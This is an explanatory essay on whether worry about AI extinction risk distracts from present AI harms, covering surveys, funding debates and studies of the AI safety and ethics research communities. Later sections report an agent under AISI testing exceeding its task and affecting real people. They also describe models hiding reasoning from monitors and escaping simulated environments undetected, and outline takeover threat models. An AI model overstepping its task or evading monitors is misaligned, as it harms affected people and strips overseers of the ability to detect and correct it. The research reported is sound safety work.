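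Some readers of Schneier on Security objected to the essay's treatment of the doomsayers. One wrote that it was out of date to call the danger remote, since many people now expected human-level AI within ten years. The reader added that countries already accept costs to prevent later damage from climate change, and that Elon Musk's opinions on other subjects, which the essay brings up, have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Another thought that the doomsayers had wrongly predicted a sudden leap in AI's abilities and should admit it. The point about dates is serious for anyone who contrasts "present" harms with "future" ones, because a person who expects a catastrophe within a decade is worrying about people alive now and does not need longtermism to justify it.

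Gebru took part in a podcast with the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman in August 2023, the month O'Neil's feature came out. Bristow and colleagues quote a complaint from the podcast that people discuss "some unknown machine entity" destroying the world when they could be discussing underpaid workers, stolen data and privacy. The quoted passage does not mention O'Neil's article.

The contrast between future threats and present harms was still in use in November 2026. In *Forget future existential threats*, an opinion piece written with Janet Heard for the South African news site Daily Maverick, Deselaers (2026) warned that alarm about AI agents might distract people from harm that AI is already doing to women. The feared future technology, unlike in 2023, was "agentic AI", systems that act independently and might go "rogue", which had prompted new calls for a pause. The present harms were misogyny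 and automated abuse of women, whereas O'Neil's feature, as described, had dealt with discrimination more broadly. The headline told readers to forget future threats, but the sentence beneath it made the weaker claim that alarm about them "might distract us", which leaves room to take both dangers seriously.

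## Does the contrast between present harms and extinction risk hold up?

People who contrast present harms with extinction risk usually make two claims. The first is that existential risk is merely hypothetical, while AI is already hurting people. The second, the distraction hypothesis, is that attention to existential risk takes attention away from present harms. Either claim could be true without the other, since a danger might distract people from other problems whether or not it is real. Researchers have tested the distraction hypothesis more directly, at least for public opinion.

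### Public opinion

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about its immediate risks, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. They also registered their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the data.

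Participants then rated possible outcomes in up to three ways. "Capability" meant how likely they thought AI was to cause the problem or be able to cause it. "Likelihood" meant the chance of it happening within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it did. The first experiment measured only capability. Hoes and Gilardi suspected that this question mixed up the other two, so they asked about likelihood and impact separately in the second experiment and used all three questions in the third.

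If reading about extinction distracts people, it should lower their ratings of immediate harms. These were the effects of the extinction headlines:

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
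| Capability, immediate harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate harms | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

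(A p-value is the probability of getting an effect at least this large by chance if the headlines made no difference. The adjustment allows for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.)

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk, but only one of the seven results for immediate harms suggests that they distracted people from those harms. That result, a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, narrowly misses statistical significance. The third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one, found no such fall. Its estimate was +0.11, and its published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, which is hard to reconcile with a true fall of 0.4.

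In the third experiment, participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the two as about equal in impact, which is odd if they took extinction literally.

This is good evidence against one version of the distraction hypothesis, in which a reader who learns about extinction stops caring about bias. But the participants read five headlines in a single survey, not years of news coverage. They could also rate every risk nine out of ten, whereas a foundation can't spend the same million dollars on two problems. Legislators have limited time, and a young researcher can usually train in only one speciality. A few hundred officials, donors and executives make most of these decisions, and they could shift their priorities without any change in public opinion.

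### Funding and regulation

Critics of existential risk talk have mostly been concerned with these decisions. In June 2023 Gebru called the talk a diversion by the same people who were putting large sums into AI companies. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned this kind of criticism into a formal argument. The first premise is that talking about existential risk has four effects: hype and investment increase, technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, companies steer discussion towards the future, and politicians legislate for future systems. The second premise is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

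Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. They think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted both the investors and the worry. AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who usually played risks down. Companies are said to steer discussion towards the future, but in 2024 Google's chief executive publicly called biased output from its Gemini image generator unacceptable and took the feature offline. Governments have also acted on present harms. California's governor signed bills against deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

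Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms had held steady or grown, and that organisations working on them were still receiving grants. The British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit did concentrate on existential risk. Grunewald attributed this to international meetings being suited to global problems, just as climate summits focus more on warming than on local air pollution.

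Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they allow that some trade-offs exist. Cleaning biased text out of training data, for instance, may do little against a system that escapes control. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.)

Their case is strongest on causes, since critics rarely showed that talk of existential risk had produced the effects they complained about. It is weaker on whether anything was lost. Interest in every aspect of AI grew after ChatGPT, so funding for AI ethics could have risen and still been lower than it would have been without the competition. An analysis from 2023 could also cover only the first months, and foundations often plan grants further ahead than that. The veto of California's bill on catastrophic risk doesn't show what would have happened to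 other bills if it had become law. The distraction hypothesis is therefore unproven for funding and regulation, while the surveys support a stronger conclusion against it for public opinion.

### Two research communities

Two studies measured how much AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used lists of keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. The two fields were almost the same size, with 2,874 papers using only safety keywords, 2,959 using only ethics keywords and 609 using both.

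Roytburg and Miller then mapped who had written papers with whom, leaving out anyone with a single paper. They found that 83.1% of the links joined authors in the same category, and they call the division a "schism". Some of their other figures suggest a milder division. Just over half of the 4,564 authors in the network had used keywords from both fields. A chain of five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the fields, but that share was still 52.9% under the shuffled labels, so most of the dependence on a few people would exist in this network even if the two fields mixed freely.

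People can read and argue with each other's work without writing papers together, so *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines how papers in AI ethics and AI safety use the other field's ideas. It covers 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 from AI safety, including preprints from laboratories' websites. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. The researchers checked 272 papers themselves. Their scores agreed only moderately with the model's at first, but substantially after they had read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores.

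On these scores, 95.4% of the papers were "disengaged", and 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 put the two sets of concerns side by side without much discussion, 59 seriously tried to connect them, and 32 rejected the other field's approach outright. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's approach (1.48% against 0.34%), but only about 26 ethics papers did so in over seven years.

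So researchers in the two fields mostly ignore each other in print and seldom argue there. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can't detect a refusal, since a paper on error rates in face recognition, for example, has no particular reason to discuss a machine takeover. Their collection also leaves out social media and forums, where people may argue more openly. Neither study tracked funding, so neither can show that one field grew at the other's expense. They do show a missed opportunity, because both fields work on opaque models, unreliable tests and weak regulation, and could learn from each other.

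### Is existential risk merely hypothetical?

Human extinction caused by AI is hypothetical in the sense that it hasn't happened. That is true of every extinction risk, so a fairer test is whether there is evidence for the steps that would lead to it. Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual argument for a takeover. People fail to specify exactly what they want from an AI system. The system adopts subgoals of its own, as in Hinton's argument. It improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people, resists their attempts to correct it, and outwits them for good. (They also describe a route through misuse, in which people use AI to make biological or chemical weapons.)

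This argument looked far-fetched to people who saw language models in 2023 as elaborate text prediction, or "spicy autocorrect", because a program that only continues sentences doesn't seem to want anything. But how a system works doesn't settle what it can do. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) warn against inferring a human-like mind from fluent language. They also use the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue assigned goals with some autonomy but without human-like intentions.

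In 2026, an agent of this kind did things its operators had not wanted during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic uses in its general releases were off, so these numbers can't be applied to ordinary use. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) calls this one of several incidents across the sector in which agents under test did things their operators had not intended.

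Developers try to catch such behaviour with monitors, often a second AI model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that several of the properties monitors depend on are weakening. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), says some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

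A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the results. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. Monitoring a model's written reasoning reveals little if the model no longer needs to write it out. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning, and at escaping a weakly protected simulated environment without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. The researchers had instructed the models to do these things, and the institute gave no figures for how often models do them in ordinary use. Monitors still caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

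OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how different stages of training affect models' ability to reason without writing and to control what they write. Its researchers concluded that models will keep getting harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent, but called their two measures imperfect.

Three researchers at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of its models as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from models pursuing unintended aims was low. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because training or safeguards had made them trustworthy. They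 did not think the company's evidence could confidently rule out such aims. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

The evidence of 2026 supports the early steps of the takeover argument better than the later ones. AI agents sometimes act against their operators' intentions, and one of the main ways of detecting this is becoming less reliable. If the METR researchers are right, safety currently depends heavily on the models' limited abilities, which companies are working to expand. None of this shows that a model has sought lasting power, that it could keep people from shutting it down, or that losing control would end in extinction. It also gives no basis for estimating the probability of extinction.

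### The sceptical case

El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that no evidence supports the later steps. The idea that a machine could set off an "intelligence explosion" by redesigning itself dates from 1965, and he writes that nobody has observed one since. Experiments in self-improvement produced modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two, and human researchers devised every major advance in model design between 2023 and 2025. Performance rose smoothly with computing power, without the sudden acceleration that an explosion would produce. El Louadi also thinks that models' tendency to flatter users suggests they are too deferential to people rather than hostile.

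He therefore classes lost jobs, bias and the concentration of power in a few companies as observable risks, and an AI takeover as speculation. Following Whittaker, he holds that talk of extinction serves to distract the public from the companies' power. It misdirects funds, lets the largest firms present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety, and leads people to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

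El Louadi is right to demand evidence for each step and to say that nobody has observed a runaway cycle of self-improvement. Some of his other evidence is weaker. He cites a fall in yearly gains on a test called MMLU, from 16.1 points to 3.6, while yearly research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But the test has a maximum score, so gains had to shrink as models approached it. Smooth progress alone is not reassuring either, because a system can gradually pass a dangerous level of ability. He also doesn't compare budgets to support the claim that funds are misdirected.

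El Louadi's evidence also stops in November 2025, and he conceded that data up to 2025 could not rule out a later acceleration. A year later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR still judged the catastrophic risk from those models to be low, and crossing the threshold does not mean that an intelligence explosion has begun. But it is no longer safe to assume that AI's contribution to its own development is negligible. El Louadi's description of current models as "narrow" is also outdated.

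Other sceptics accept that a dangerous superintelligence is possible but expect people to stop it in time, by not building it, denying it weapons or switching it off. Swoboda and colleagues, like Hinton, doubt that people could switch such a system off once it exists. AISI's results raise another problem, because people can only intervene if they notice something is wrong.

Another argument is that AI becomes dangerous mainly through human failings such as carelessness, so correcting those would also address the extinction risk. The incident at AISI partly supports this. The testers had given a capable agent access to the internet, and before resuming their riskiest tests they restricted that access and began monitoring runs in real time. The incident also doesn't fit neatly into the contrast between present harms and future risks. It affected real people in 2026, as a wrongful arrest does,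 but it happened because an AI system went beyond what its operators had asked, which is what the people called AI Doomers had been warning about.
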